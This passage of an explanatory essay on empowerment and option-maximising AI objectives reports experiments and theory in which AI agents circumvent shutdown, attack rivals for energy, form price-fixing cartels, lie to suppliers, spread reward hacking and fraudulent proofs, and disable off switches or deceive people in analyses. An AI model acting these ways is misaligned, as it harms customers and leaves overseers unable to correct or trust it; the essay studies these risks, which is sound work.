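- In the *two-stock* task, the model could collect up to 10 units per step, divided between two goods. Each extra unit of a good earned less than the last, and there was a penalty for imbalance. Both models tended to put everything into one good.

The worst failure came in the two-level task. GPT-4o mini managed both quantities well at first, then started overfeeding one of them. From step 31 it raised the dose by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, to 325. By then the quantity was 10,984 units above its target of 100. Under the scoring rule, that dose earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting. The model only needed to stop and wait, as it had done in the single-level task.

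In one run of the two-stock task, Claude divided its choices fairly evenly for several steps, then collected only the first good from step 11 on. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their results but didn't eliminate the problem.

These models' behaviour lost them points, so they weren't gaming the score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising during long tasks, or may copy the pattern of their own recent replies. The second explanation fits the worst run well, because 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy sequence to continue. If it is correct, the run shows a weakness in following instructions over many steps rather than a desire for more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out failures by reading the logs and don't report how often they happened, though some runs had none. Much stronger models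 have since replaced both of these, so the results are a poor guide to how often current systems fail this way.

*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises a related worry about models that make ecological decisions. They normally choose to protect living things, but they might not if they are given a quota, threatened with being decommissioned, or told to treat one measure as the sole objective.

Experiments have also tested directly whether models resist shutdown. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that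 the instruction took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining exactly how to comply.

The models had been told to finish a task, so their behaviour looks more like a way to finish it, or confusion about which instruction mattered more, than a goal of continuing to run. That is probably why clearer instructions worked so well. An agent whose objective is to maximise its options would understand the same instructions and still have a reason to ignore them.

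### Short horizons, upper limits and penalties

A short planning horizon is the simplest restraint. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone will switch off the agent with 8 reachable states. If it looks one day ahead, the 1% risk is below its 6.4% threshold, so it leaves the switch alone. If it looks seven days ahead, the total risk is 6.8%, so it disables the switch. Turner and colleagues' results also depend on foresight. If rewards are random and an agent cares only about the next state, it has no tendency to choose a door with more options behind it.

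An agent with a short horizon, however, will miss useful plans that take longer. It will also still resist if it sees someone reaching for the off switch, because that shutdown falls within its horizon. The choice of horizon can also be arbitrary. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows.

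An upper limit on the score would stop the agent from gathering resources indefinitely. If anything above 2.5 bits counted as 2.5, an agent with 8 reachable states would have no reason to look for a ninth, except as insurance. But the limit makes the off-switch problem worse. Since 7 states and 8 states are now both worth 2.5 bits, the agent can disable the switch without lowering its score, and it will do so if there is any risk of shutdown, however small. It would accept shutdown only if being off also met the target. Another practical worry is that the models in *BioBlue* had clear targets and sometimes ignored them.

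The other obvious restraint is a penalty for gaining power. If an agent has an ordinary task, such as making tea, a designer can subtract the penalty from the task reward, and the agent may find a way to do the task without gaining much power. For an option-maximiser, the reward and the penalty measure nearly the same thing. Subtracting half of its empowerment halves every score and leaves its preferences unchanged, but if the designer subtracted twice its empowerment, the agent would prefer to be off.

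A penalty only on increases above the agent's present 3 bits would stop it from gathering fuel but wouldn't protect the shutdown switch, because disabling the switch leaves the agent with fewer options than it has now. The designer could instead compare each action with doing nothing. If the chance of shutdown is 10%, doing nothing gives the agent 2.7 bits on average, so disabling the switch counts as a gain of 0.11 bits. A penalty larger than that gain would deter the agent from disabling the switch. But penalising every gain by more than its size would also remove the agent's reason to do anything else.

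A more workable version penalises acquiring resources instead of empowerment. The agent could earn points for the variety of movements it can make in one room, and lose points for any electricity, money or network access it acquires. This could work if the designer lists every resource that matters and sets the penalties high enough, but these objectives were meant to avoid that kind of specification.

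## Conflict, cooperation and oversight among many competing agents

An option-maximiser on its own gathers fuel because fuel makes more futures possible. If a second agent wants the same fuel, each can gain by keeping it from the other. In their original paper, Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest viewing agents driven by causal entropic forces as "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for food.

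Hibbard makes a similar argument about agents with ordinary goals. Such an agent does better when it has more options and when its competitors have fewer. His Othello program, which counted its own moves minus its opponent's, exploited both advantages. Outside a board game, an agent could narrow people's options without using force. Hibbard imagines a company called Omniscience, whose AI talks to its customers all day and knows who influences whom. The AI could avoid mentioning choices it didn't want a customer to make, get the customer's friends to apply pressure, or punish unwelcome choices by spreading gossip.

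When io9 asked Wissner-Gross how friendly such a superintelligence would be, he had no general answer, but he denied that competition was inevitable. If cooperating gives agents more possible futures, they should cooperate, as the two discs in his simulation did when they pulled a string together. His example of competition was automated trading systems, which compete with one another for scarce resources. The fastest have come to respond rather little to the human economy, because events on a human timescale hardly affect their success.

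Trading systems show how an agent can come to ignore people without any hostility, because people act too slowly to affect its score. The comparison is imperfect, since these systems seek profit rather than a wide range of possible futures, and people own them and can turn them off.

### Sixteen units and two rivals

Two option-maximisers may fight or share, depending on details of the objective that a designer might not connect with conflict. Suppose two agents, Red and Blue, each hold 8 units of a resource. Either can start a fight, which destroys 2 units, gives the winner the remaining 14 and leaves the loser with no options.

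If each unit gives an agent one reachable state, an even split is worth log₂ 8, or 3 bits, to each of them. Winning is worth log₂ 14, or 3.81 bits, and losing is worth 0. An agent with a chance p of winning therefore fights when

3.81p > 3,

which is when p is above 79%. Here too, the logarithm makes the agent cautious.

Now suppose that each unit is a switch that the agent can independently turn on or off. Eight switches have 256 combinations, or 8 bits, and 14 switches give 14 bits. The agent now fights when 14p is more than 8, which is when p is above 57%. The objective is still empowerment and the fight is the same, but a unit does something different for its owner.

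Other versions of the objective give other thresholds:

| What the agent maximises | Chance of winning above which it fights |
|---|---|
| Empowerment, one state per unit | 79% |
| Empowerment, one two-way choice per unit | 57% |
| Entropy of outcomes, one state per unit | 53% |
| Its own empowerment minus its rival's | 50% |
| Empowerment capped at 3 bits, one state per unit | Never |

The entropy-maximiser is more willing to fight because uncertainty raises its score, as it did with the risk of shutdown. The fourth agent uses the equivalent of Hibbard's Othello feature. It is not deterred by the resources that fighting destroys, as long as its rival is likely to lose more. The capped agent can't raise its score by winning, so it has no reason to start a fight for gain.

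Extra resources could either add to the number of states an agent can reach or multiply it. A second tank of fuel can add states by extending a vehicle's range. A second computer that runs independently of the first can multiply them, because every state of one can be combined with every state of the other. An agent that can use its resources in parallel therefore has more reason to fight for them than one that has to use them one after another.

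The same arithmetic supports Wissner-Gross's point about cooperation. If trade raised each agent's holdings from 8 units to 12, and the winner of a fight still ended up with 14, the threshold would rise from 79% to 94% in the first case and from 57% to 86% in the second.

### Bargains, promises and fear

Because fighting destroys 2 units, two agents that agree about the odds can always find a division that both prefer to a fight. Suppose Red has an 80% chance of winning and each unit is one state. Fighting is worth an average of 3.05 bits to Red, and 9 units are worth 3.17, so Blue can avoid a fight by handing over one unit. Blue keeps 7 units, worth 2.81 bits, compared with an average of 0.76 from fighting. If the units are switches, Red needs at least 12 of them to prefer peace, but Blue still does better with the remaining 4 than by fighting.

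The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and asked why wars happen anyway. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose Red and Blue each believe they have a 60% chance of winning. If the units are switches, each expects 8.4 bits from a fight and so demands at least 8.4 units. Their demands total at least 16.8 units, but only 16 are available.

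Fearon's second answer is that one side may be unable to commit to a bargain. Suppose each unit is one state, both agents care only about what they will hold next year, and Blue is growing. Red would have a 60% chance of winning a fight today but only a 20% chance next year. Next year, Blue could therefore demand all but 2 units, and Red would accept, because 2 units are worth 1 bit and fighting would be worth only 0.76 bits. Fighting today is worth 2.28 bits to Red, so it attacks now, although its chance of winning is well below the 79% threshold.

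Both would be better off if Blue could promise to leave Red 5 units next year. Red would get 2.32 bits and Blue would get 3.46, compared with the 1.52 bits it can expect from a fight today. But once Blue is strong, it has no reason to keep the promise, and Red knows this.

Fear can start a fight even when neither side is growing. If whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, Red can expect 2.67 bits from striking. If Red waits, it expects 3 bits if Blue is peaceful and 1.14 if Blue strikes. Red does better by striking if it thinks there is more than an 18% chance that Blue is about to. Blue makes the same calculation, so each agent has more reason to suspect the other if it knows the other suspects it. Even an agent with its score capped at 3 bits, which would never fight for gain, strikes first if it puts the chance of an attack above 43%.

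Software might be able to make promises that governments can't. Two programs could show each other their code, or give some of their units to a third party that returns them only if both keep the peace. Hibbard suggests that AI systems serving different people might share their models of the world and negotiate a single utility function. But it is hard to check that an agent runs the code it shows and won't change it later, especially if it can rewrite itself.

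### Groups that share their futures

Simulations of animal groups give a much friendlier picture of option-maximisers. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* describes eight agents that have to choose between two doors. One door leads to four further paths and the other to only one, but the agents don't know which is which. If door A is the better one, spreading the agents evenly over all five paths sends each of them through A with a probability of 4/5. If door B is the better one, the probability is 1/5. Averaging over both possibilities gives the chance that A of the N agents choose door A:

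P(A) = ½ C(N, A) [(4/5)ᴬ(1/5)ᴺ⁻ᴬ + (1/5)ᴬ(4/5)ᴺ⁻ᴬ].

C(N, A) is the number of ways to pick A agents out of N. All eight agents go through the same door about 17% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. They tend to stay together even though none of them knows which door is better.

A similar rule covers an agent that arrives after others have chosen and doesn't know how many futures lie behind either door. If A agents have taken one door and B the other, the new agent takes the first door with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). After three agents have gone left and none right, the next goes left 80% of the time. This makes the group good at avoiding danger. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of noticing a hidden threat, there is a 65% chance that at least one will notice it, and the others will tend to follow that one to safety.

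Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner found something similar in *Intrinsically Motivated Collective Motion* (2019). Each simulated agent moved to maximise the number of different views it could have in the future. The agents formed flocks that stayed together, faced the same way and avoided collisions, though no rule required any of this.

In the door model, agents lose nothing by staying together, because an agent that takes a path leaves it open for the others. That assumption is fair for fish choosing a direction but poor for agents dividing up electricity. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* acknowledges that its framework has no clear way to handle groups whose members want different things.

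### Language models with too little energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a world where resources could run out. They based it on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. Each agent lost 2 units of energy by moving and 1 by staying still, and died when it ran out. It could share energy with a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The instructions described the world and the available actions but gave the agents no goal.

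In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. Before attacking, one agent messaged its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models habits that favour survival, but their results support a weaker claim. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83% would be five attacks. When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. A firm desire to survive shouldn't depend on whether the situation is called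 a game. GPT-4.1, a newer model from the same company as GPT-4o, never attacked under either description. The models all learned from large collections of human writing, so the differences between them probably come from their later training.

A longer simulation with two rich patches of food bears more directly on open-ended objectives. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit. Those running on GPT-4o kept exploring even though they also had enough to live on.

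*You Only Align Once* (2026) uses another version of Sugarscape, where the problem is cheating rather than killing. Each of its 100 agents needs both sugar and spice, but half use up sugar quickly and half use up spice quickly, so they have to trade to survive. After agreeing to a trade, an agent can honour it or keep the goods. A cheating agent gains once, but if its neighbours starve or stop trusting it, it has nobody to trade with. The proposal is to spread cooperation through the population from "seed" agents. Dependence on others gives agents a reason not to cheat, much as trade gave them a reason not to fight in the 16-unit example by raising the odds of winning they needed before fighting was worthwhile.

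### Cartels and broken truces

Much more capable models have competed in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the AI testing company Andon Labs. Each model manages a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. This goal is narrower than keeping futures open, but it is also open-ended, and money is one of the first things an option-maximiser would want.

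Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later moved towards similar arrangements, such as dividing up the products.

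Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, came close to Hibbard's description of an agent that gains by narrowing a rival's options. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

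Results from September 2026 show that willingness to collude can change quickly from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda, when it was paying $1.35.

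The three newest models then played four games against each other, and also ran a machine alone in six separate runs:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All three agents made less money when they had rivals nearby. A cartel can recover some of that money at the expense of customers, who have no say in it. Cooperation among agents therefore does not always benefit people. When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had proposed, it became a less reliable partner for its rivals, but customers paid less for drinks.

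Simulated customers and suppliers are also easier to make money from than real ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. Three days is a short time to judge a business, but these models were not yet strong competitors in an ordinary market.

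### How cheating spreads

Agents also influence one another by example. Sumer Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In the first experiment, single agents worked on 20 problems, some of which had a faulty test or two contradictory tests. Some agents worked without help, while others saw a cheat that worked, either as anonymous code or as a teammate's submission that the system had accepted.

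Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most of the experiments used a single model, but one tested the effect of an accepted cheat on other models, and the series covered six models in all.

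A case at Google DeepMind shows how fast cheating can spread among agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving mathematical statements and storing accepted proofs in a shared library. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Others searched the library for good techniques and found fraudulent proofs. The group had solved 37 problems legitimately before this, and it then got fraudulent proofs accepted for the remaining 34 within 27 minutes.

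More agents objected than cheated. According to tbreak, about 24% acted as whistleblowers by checking the false proofs, warning others, filing complaints and suggesting better checks. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* offers a less alarming explanation for a similar case, in which bad behaviour spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. An agent probably would not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may mainly have encouraged agents that were already close to cheating. That would also explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report the others. But it can't explain Vaid's results, because in those experiments the researcher chose which agents saw the cheat.

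None of these agents had an option-maximising objective. But the way cheating spread doesn't depend on the agents' objectives, as long as they learn from whatever seems to have worked for others. If one empowerment-maximiser found a flaw in its sensors or scoring, the discovery would spread through a shared library in the same way.

### Why many agents are harder to oversee

*Oversight* is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing and to correct or stop it. With a single agent, the main worry is that it might interfere with its off switch. But a large group of agents can escape control even if every member would obey an order to stop.

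Overseeing many agents is difficult partly because of their number. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a flaw in the rules, there is a 63% chance that at least one will find it, and the others can then copy that agent. Similarly, if an order to stop has an independent 99% chance of reaching each agent, it has only a 37% chance of reaching all 100. Any agent that misses the order may still have the password, money or code that the others had.

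Speed makes this worse. A supervisor who checked the DeepMind agents every half-hour could have missed the whole episode. Finance has a longer record of such failures. Hibbard cites errors in automated trading programs that cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. The loss built up in about 45 minutes. The money was gone before people understood what was happening, even though the programs weren't trying to escape anyone's control.

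Responsibility can also be hard to assign. One DeepMind agent found the flaw in a proof checker that people had written, other agents exploited it, and the platform automatically published every accepted proof. Punishing or retraining the first agent would have left the false proofs in the library. In a cartel, each message may look like ordinary business when read alone, and only someone who compares all the agents' prices sees that they moved together.

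No single off switch covers agents that belong to different owners. A company that turns off its own trading system loses business to companies that leave theirs running, so each may wait for the others to go first. Agents may also gain or lose when other agents are switched off. In the 16-unit example, an agent that holds 12 units because of trade and would hold only 8 without its partner has a reason to give up as many as 3 units to stop someone switching the partner off. An agent that could take over a rival's 8 units has a reason to get the rival switched off, and would report misconduct by the rival even if none had occurred.

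In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues describe three ways that groups of AI agents can fail. Agents may want the same outcome but fail to coordinate, they may fight because they want different outcomes, or they may cooperate when people don't want them to. The categories matter for oversight because preventing one kind of failure can make another worse. For instance, private messages between agents help them avoid accidents and settle disputes, but also help them fix prices.

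### Selection against restraint

Competition could also change which agents exist. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection occurs whenever agents differ, later agents resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that do badly. If an agent that deceives people or gathers power earns more for its owner, companies will tend to copy it, even if none of them wants a deceptive agent. Hibbard makes the related prediction that a company or country barely able to build a superintelligent AI may compromise on ethics in order to have one at all.

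Competition could produce an objective that nobody chose. Designers might give their agents ordinary tasks, but the agents that kept more money and options in reserve would survive more setbacks. After enough rounds, the survivors might act much like option-maximisers. This is a less ambitious version of Land's argument about competition, since it requires only that agents behave as if they valued options, not that they want intelligence for its own sake.

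The vending results offer some evidence that choosing agents by profit favours those that misbehave. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and performed worse. When each model ran a machine alone, Opus 5, which joined cartels, averaged $11,182, while Opus 5.5, which refused to collude, averaged $9,235. But the solo runs had no rivals to collude with, so the refusal can't explain the gap. An owner choosing purely by profit would have picked GPT-6 Astra, which had the best solo result, $15,515, and which Andon Labs never caught lying. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than either of its two opponents in the Arena and finished last.

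Selection favours misconduct only where misconduct helps an agent spread. It can favour restraint just as strongly when people control which agents spread. Wolves that bit people, for example, were presumably less likely to become the ancestors of dogs. But companies under pressure may select agents for whatever looks good in the quarterly accounts, and an agent that deceives customers undetected may look better there than one that gets caught.

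People could lose influence even if every agent stayed honest. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do most of the work, those institutions will have less reason to pay attention to what people want. This could happen without any agent seizing power, through steps that each look sensible. A company that replaces its managers with AI makes more money, and a government that relies on AI to draft its laws gets them sooner.

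Wissner-Gross's trading systems are a small example of an activity that runs largely without regard to people, although people still own the profits. One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that pensioners and children do little paid work, yet keep their property and rights. The reply is that the people who enforce those rights have families and will grow old themselves, and courts and police forces staffed mostly by AI would not have the same reasons to enforce them. This matters less if people can settle the rules while institutions still depend on them, but the argument includes no estimate of how long that will be.

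### Rivals and laws as restraints

Many agents can also limit one another, which is an advantage over having a single powerful one. Cartels among agents running vending machines kept collapsing because each member could earn more by undercutting the rest. An agent that tried to take over a market, or a country, would face others with as much to lose. This helps people only if the agents' interests conflict in the right places. Two copies of the same model may be more likely to cooperate than two models from different companies, so a monitor should probably not be a copy of the agent it watches.

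Law affects option-maximisers fairly predictably, because confiscating resources lowers their score. Suppose Red is 90% sure it would beat Blue, and a court would take everything from an aggressor it caught. If each unit is one state, fighting is worth 3.43 bits before any punishment and peace is worth 3 bits, so a 13% chance of getting caught is enough to make Red prefer peace. If each unit is a switch, the chance has to be at least 37%. An ordinary police force could achieve either rate. Law also eases the commitment problem, because Blue can sign a contract that a court will enforce after Blue has grown stronger.

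A court can restrain agents only if it is stronger than they are and can tell who did what. An agent that has hidden a copy of itself and half its money abroad doesn't lose everything when a court shuts it down. An agent can also gain options by influencing the judge or the people who write the laws. Knowing about a law deters an agent only if it cares about the law itself or expects someone to enforce it. Opus 5 knew about the Sherman Act, but it was in a simulation with no regulator and had no reason to expect enforcement.

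Regulators can do a lot before a crime takes place. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, which gives people time to react. A similar rule for the DeepMind agents might have paused the shared library when the group solved 34 hard problems in less than half an hour. It would also have helped to let the whistleblowers freeze a suspicious proof until a person had looked at it, though an agent could abuse that power to hold back its rivals.

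Hibbard sees a dilemma in choosing between one superintelligent system and many. With many competing systems, it would be hard to predict how they would interact or to enforce safety rules on all of them. A single system would be easier to predict, but it would have absolute power over humanity, and whoever controlled it would be strongly tempted to abuse that power. He also doubts that anyone will get to choose, because companies and countries may each build their own system if they can't agree to share one.

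## Maximising human options instead of the machine's own

All the agents in these conflicts pursue options for themselves. Under an alternative objective, *human empowerment*, the machine applies the same measure to people's options and chooses the actions that leave them with the most influence over the future. An agent maximising its own options would hoard the fuel on the grid, but it would have a reason to hand the fuel over if it were maximising a person's options instead.

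### Robot guidelines without words

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. They must not injure people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders, and they must protect themselves, with the earlier laws taking priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argued that robots can't apply these laws as written, since even people go to court over what counts as harm. They proposed a quantity to stand in for each law:

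- *Human empowerment* is the most information that a person's actions can carry into what that person later senses. It stands in for protecting people.
- *Transfer empowerment* is the most information that the person's actions can carry into what the robot later senses. It stands in for obedience.
- *Robot empowerment* is the ordinary measure applied to the robot. It stands in for self-protection.

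In one simulation, a laser beam blocked a person's path but couldn't damage the robot. When the person was near the beam, their empowerment was highest if the robot stood in it, because they could then walk past, and low if the robot stood beside them, in their way. A robot that maximised human empowerment would therefore step into the beam when someone needed to pass, without any rule about lasers.

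When the robot was far away, its position made no difference to the person, so human empowerment gave it no reason to come back. Transfer empowerment gives it one, because the robot must stay where the person can affect it. It also rewards the robot for responding consistently. If the robot always moves left when the person raises a hand, the person has gained a simple command. Maximising the robot's influence over what the person senses would also keep it nearby, but would give the robot a reason to take control away from the person.

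Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which a companion character followed a mixture of these measures. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion saved itself first and then rescued the player, who had more health. This breaks Asimov's order of priority, but it may have been best for the player, who lost a little health and kept an ally. A strict order would not work with these measures, because some action nearly always raises human empowerment by a tiny amount, so the robot would never act on the other two.

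Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough if the robot planned far enough ahead, because a robot has to stay in working order to protect someone next year. If they are right, a machine that maximises human options still has a reason to preserve itself, but that reason depends on how useful it predicts it will be.

### Assistants that leave decisions to people

Yuqing Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). Empowerment takes too long to calculate in most settings, so they used a substitute, which Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The assistant simulates the person acting at random and measures how widely the end points vary. This is quick, but like path entropy, it can count variation caused by chance as control by the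 person.

In a Moon-landing game, Du and colleagues added a software copilot whose reward included the pilot's empowerment. The copilot helped the pilot land when empowerment had a moderate weight, but when the weight was too high, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft on the ground has fewer places to go.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied human empowerment to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often start well and then write a long block based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing text that anyone could have predicted, and much more at the next real decision. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable text and then stop. From a finished program, it picks a starting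 point and finds the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η.

P is the probability that a language model gives to the continuation, and η (eta) sets how predictable the continuation must be. With η = 0.32, P must be above 80%. Suppose the model gives the next four words probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 40%. The first three together have a probability of 92%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 37%, so the training example ends after three words.

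Empower needs no ratings from users. Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on another language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. In tests with a simulated programmer, Empower nearly tripled the success rate on average compared with ordinary training on the same kind of text.

Eighteen people then tried an Empower assistant and an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and 78% said they would rather use the Empower assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's. But it made only about 208 suggestions per person, against 333, so people accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 against 21. Its main advantage seems to have been fewer interruptions. Its suggestions were also about half as long, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from stopping at decisions and how much from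 being brief.

Predictability is an imperfect guide to influence, too. A command to delete a folder may matter a great deal even though it is easy to guess, and a variable's name may be hard to guess but make no difference. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate rough and tested it only on competition problems.

Helping someone now can also conflict with helping them later. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes cases where students ask for guidance but not the answer. An assistant scores well if it explains the groundwork and leaves the answer to the student. An assistant that finished every predictable line would save the student time, but the student might never learn to write those lines alone.

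### A measure of long-term human power

Heitzig and Potham wanted an objective that covers many people over a long time. They begin with goals instead of information. A goal is any set of outcomes that a person might want to bring about, and the AI makes no attempt to guess which goals the person really has. It estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, allowing for mistakes, habits and what other people are likely to do. The person's power in bits is

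W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g.

Heitzig and Potham set ζ (zeta) to 2, which favours reliable control. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1 bit. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible prizes, the person can get any given prize with a probability of ½, so their power is log₂(4 × (½)²), or 0 bits. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, since the person can still choose which coin to toss.

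The AI's score at each moment combines everyone's power:

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η, summed over all people.

With ξ (xi) set to 1, each person adds one divided by their effective number of options to the sum, which the AI tries to keep small. The parameter η here is different from the η in Empower. Setting it slightly above 1 discourages the AI from causing a severe loss of human power now to increase it later. The AI then adds up its expected future scores, giving later ones less weight.

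This formula protects people who have few options. If two people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with only one option, that person alone contributes 1, so no number of extra options for the other can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 for this reason.

But the protection fails with three people. If all three have two options, the sum is 1.5. Cutting one person to a single option improves the score if each of the others ends up with more than four. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove a general condition implying that protecting one person against gains to a million others requires a ξ of about 20. At that setting, however, someone with one bit more power than the weakest person counts for about a millionth as much, so the AI would attend almost entirely to whoever had the least power.

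The maximisation is *soft*, meaning that the AI usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others. It chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

(−Q(a))^(−β).

Q(a) is the total score the AI expects after the action, which is always negative, and β sets how strongly it favours the best action. With β = 5, an action worth −1 is 32 times as likely as one worth −2. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to leave out some important aspects of power. An AI that maximised the measure might push those aspects to terrible values. Softness reduces this risk and lets the AI explore, but an AI that faced the choice between −1 and −2 a hundred times would have about a 95% chance of taking the worse action at least once.

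Because the measure allows for human error, the AI avoids offering too many choices. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person picks what they want. For b = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, but under the same model the person would get the one they want only about 53% of the time. Most people would probably prefer fewer options, which a larger ζ would produce.

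The analysis of off switches is less reassuring. Suppose the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. It will usually leave the pause button working, since a pause deprives the person of its help only temporarily, but disable the destroy button, because losing the robot would permanently reduce the person's power. The more useful the robot is, the more reason it has to resist being stopped, and if it considers itself very helpful, it may disable the pause button too.

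Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might deceive people about one another's intentions, for instance if false beliefs helped them to cooperate. They say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power as the AI measures it. But people most need an off switch when the AI's measurement is wrong, and the AI would then disable the switch because the faulty measurement showed an increase in human power.

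The 2025 paper tests the objective in one small grid world. A locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach, and only the robot could open it. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce a useful sequence of actions without a specified task. But the world contained only one person and no off switch, so the experiment didn't test the formula for combining people's power or the predictions about shutdown. The 2026 paper adds proofs but no simulations.

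### Is empowerment almost enough?

Jacob Cannell makes the most ambitious case for human empowerment in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Like Omohundro, he argues that knowledge, wealth, health and influence help with nearly any long-term goal, so an AI could help people by giving them more of these things, without a detailed model of their values. Such a model would be hard to build because human values are complicated and people may change a great deal over the centuries.

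Cannell also thinks that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design. Both would need to predict the future, recognise themselves and other people in it, and estimate how much power each would have. The only difference would be whose power went into the final score. Any technical obstacle to building the altruistic kind would therefore probably hold back the selfish kind as well.

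The similarity also makes altruistic and selfish AIs hard to tell apart, as Cannell acknowledges. An altruistic AI would start by gathering resources and improving itself, because that would help it empower people later. A selfish AI would do the same and might claim to be altruistic. Cannell suggests testing AI systems in simulated worlds and inspecting their internal workings. Until such methods are reliable, people would have to let an AI become powerful before they could see how it used its power.

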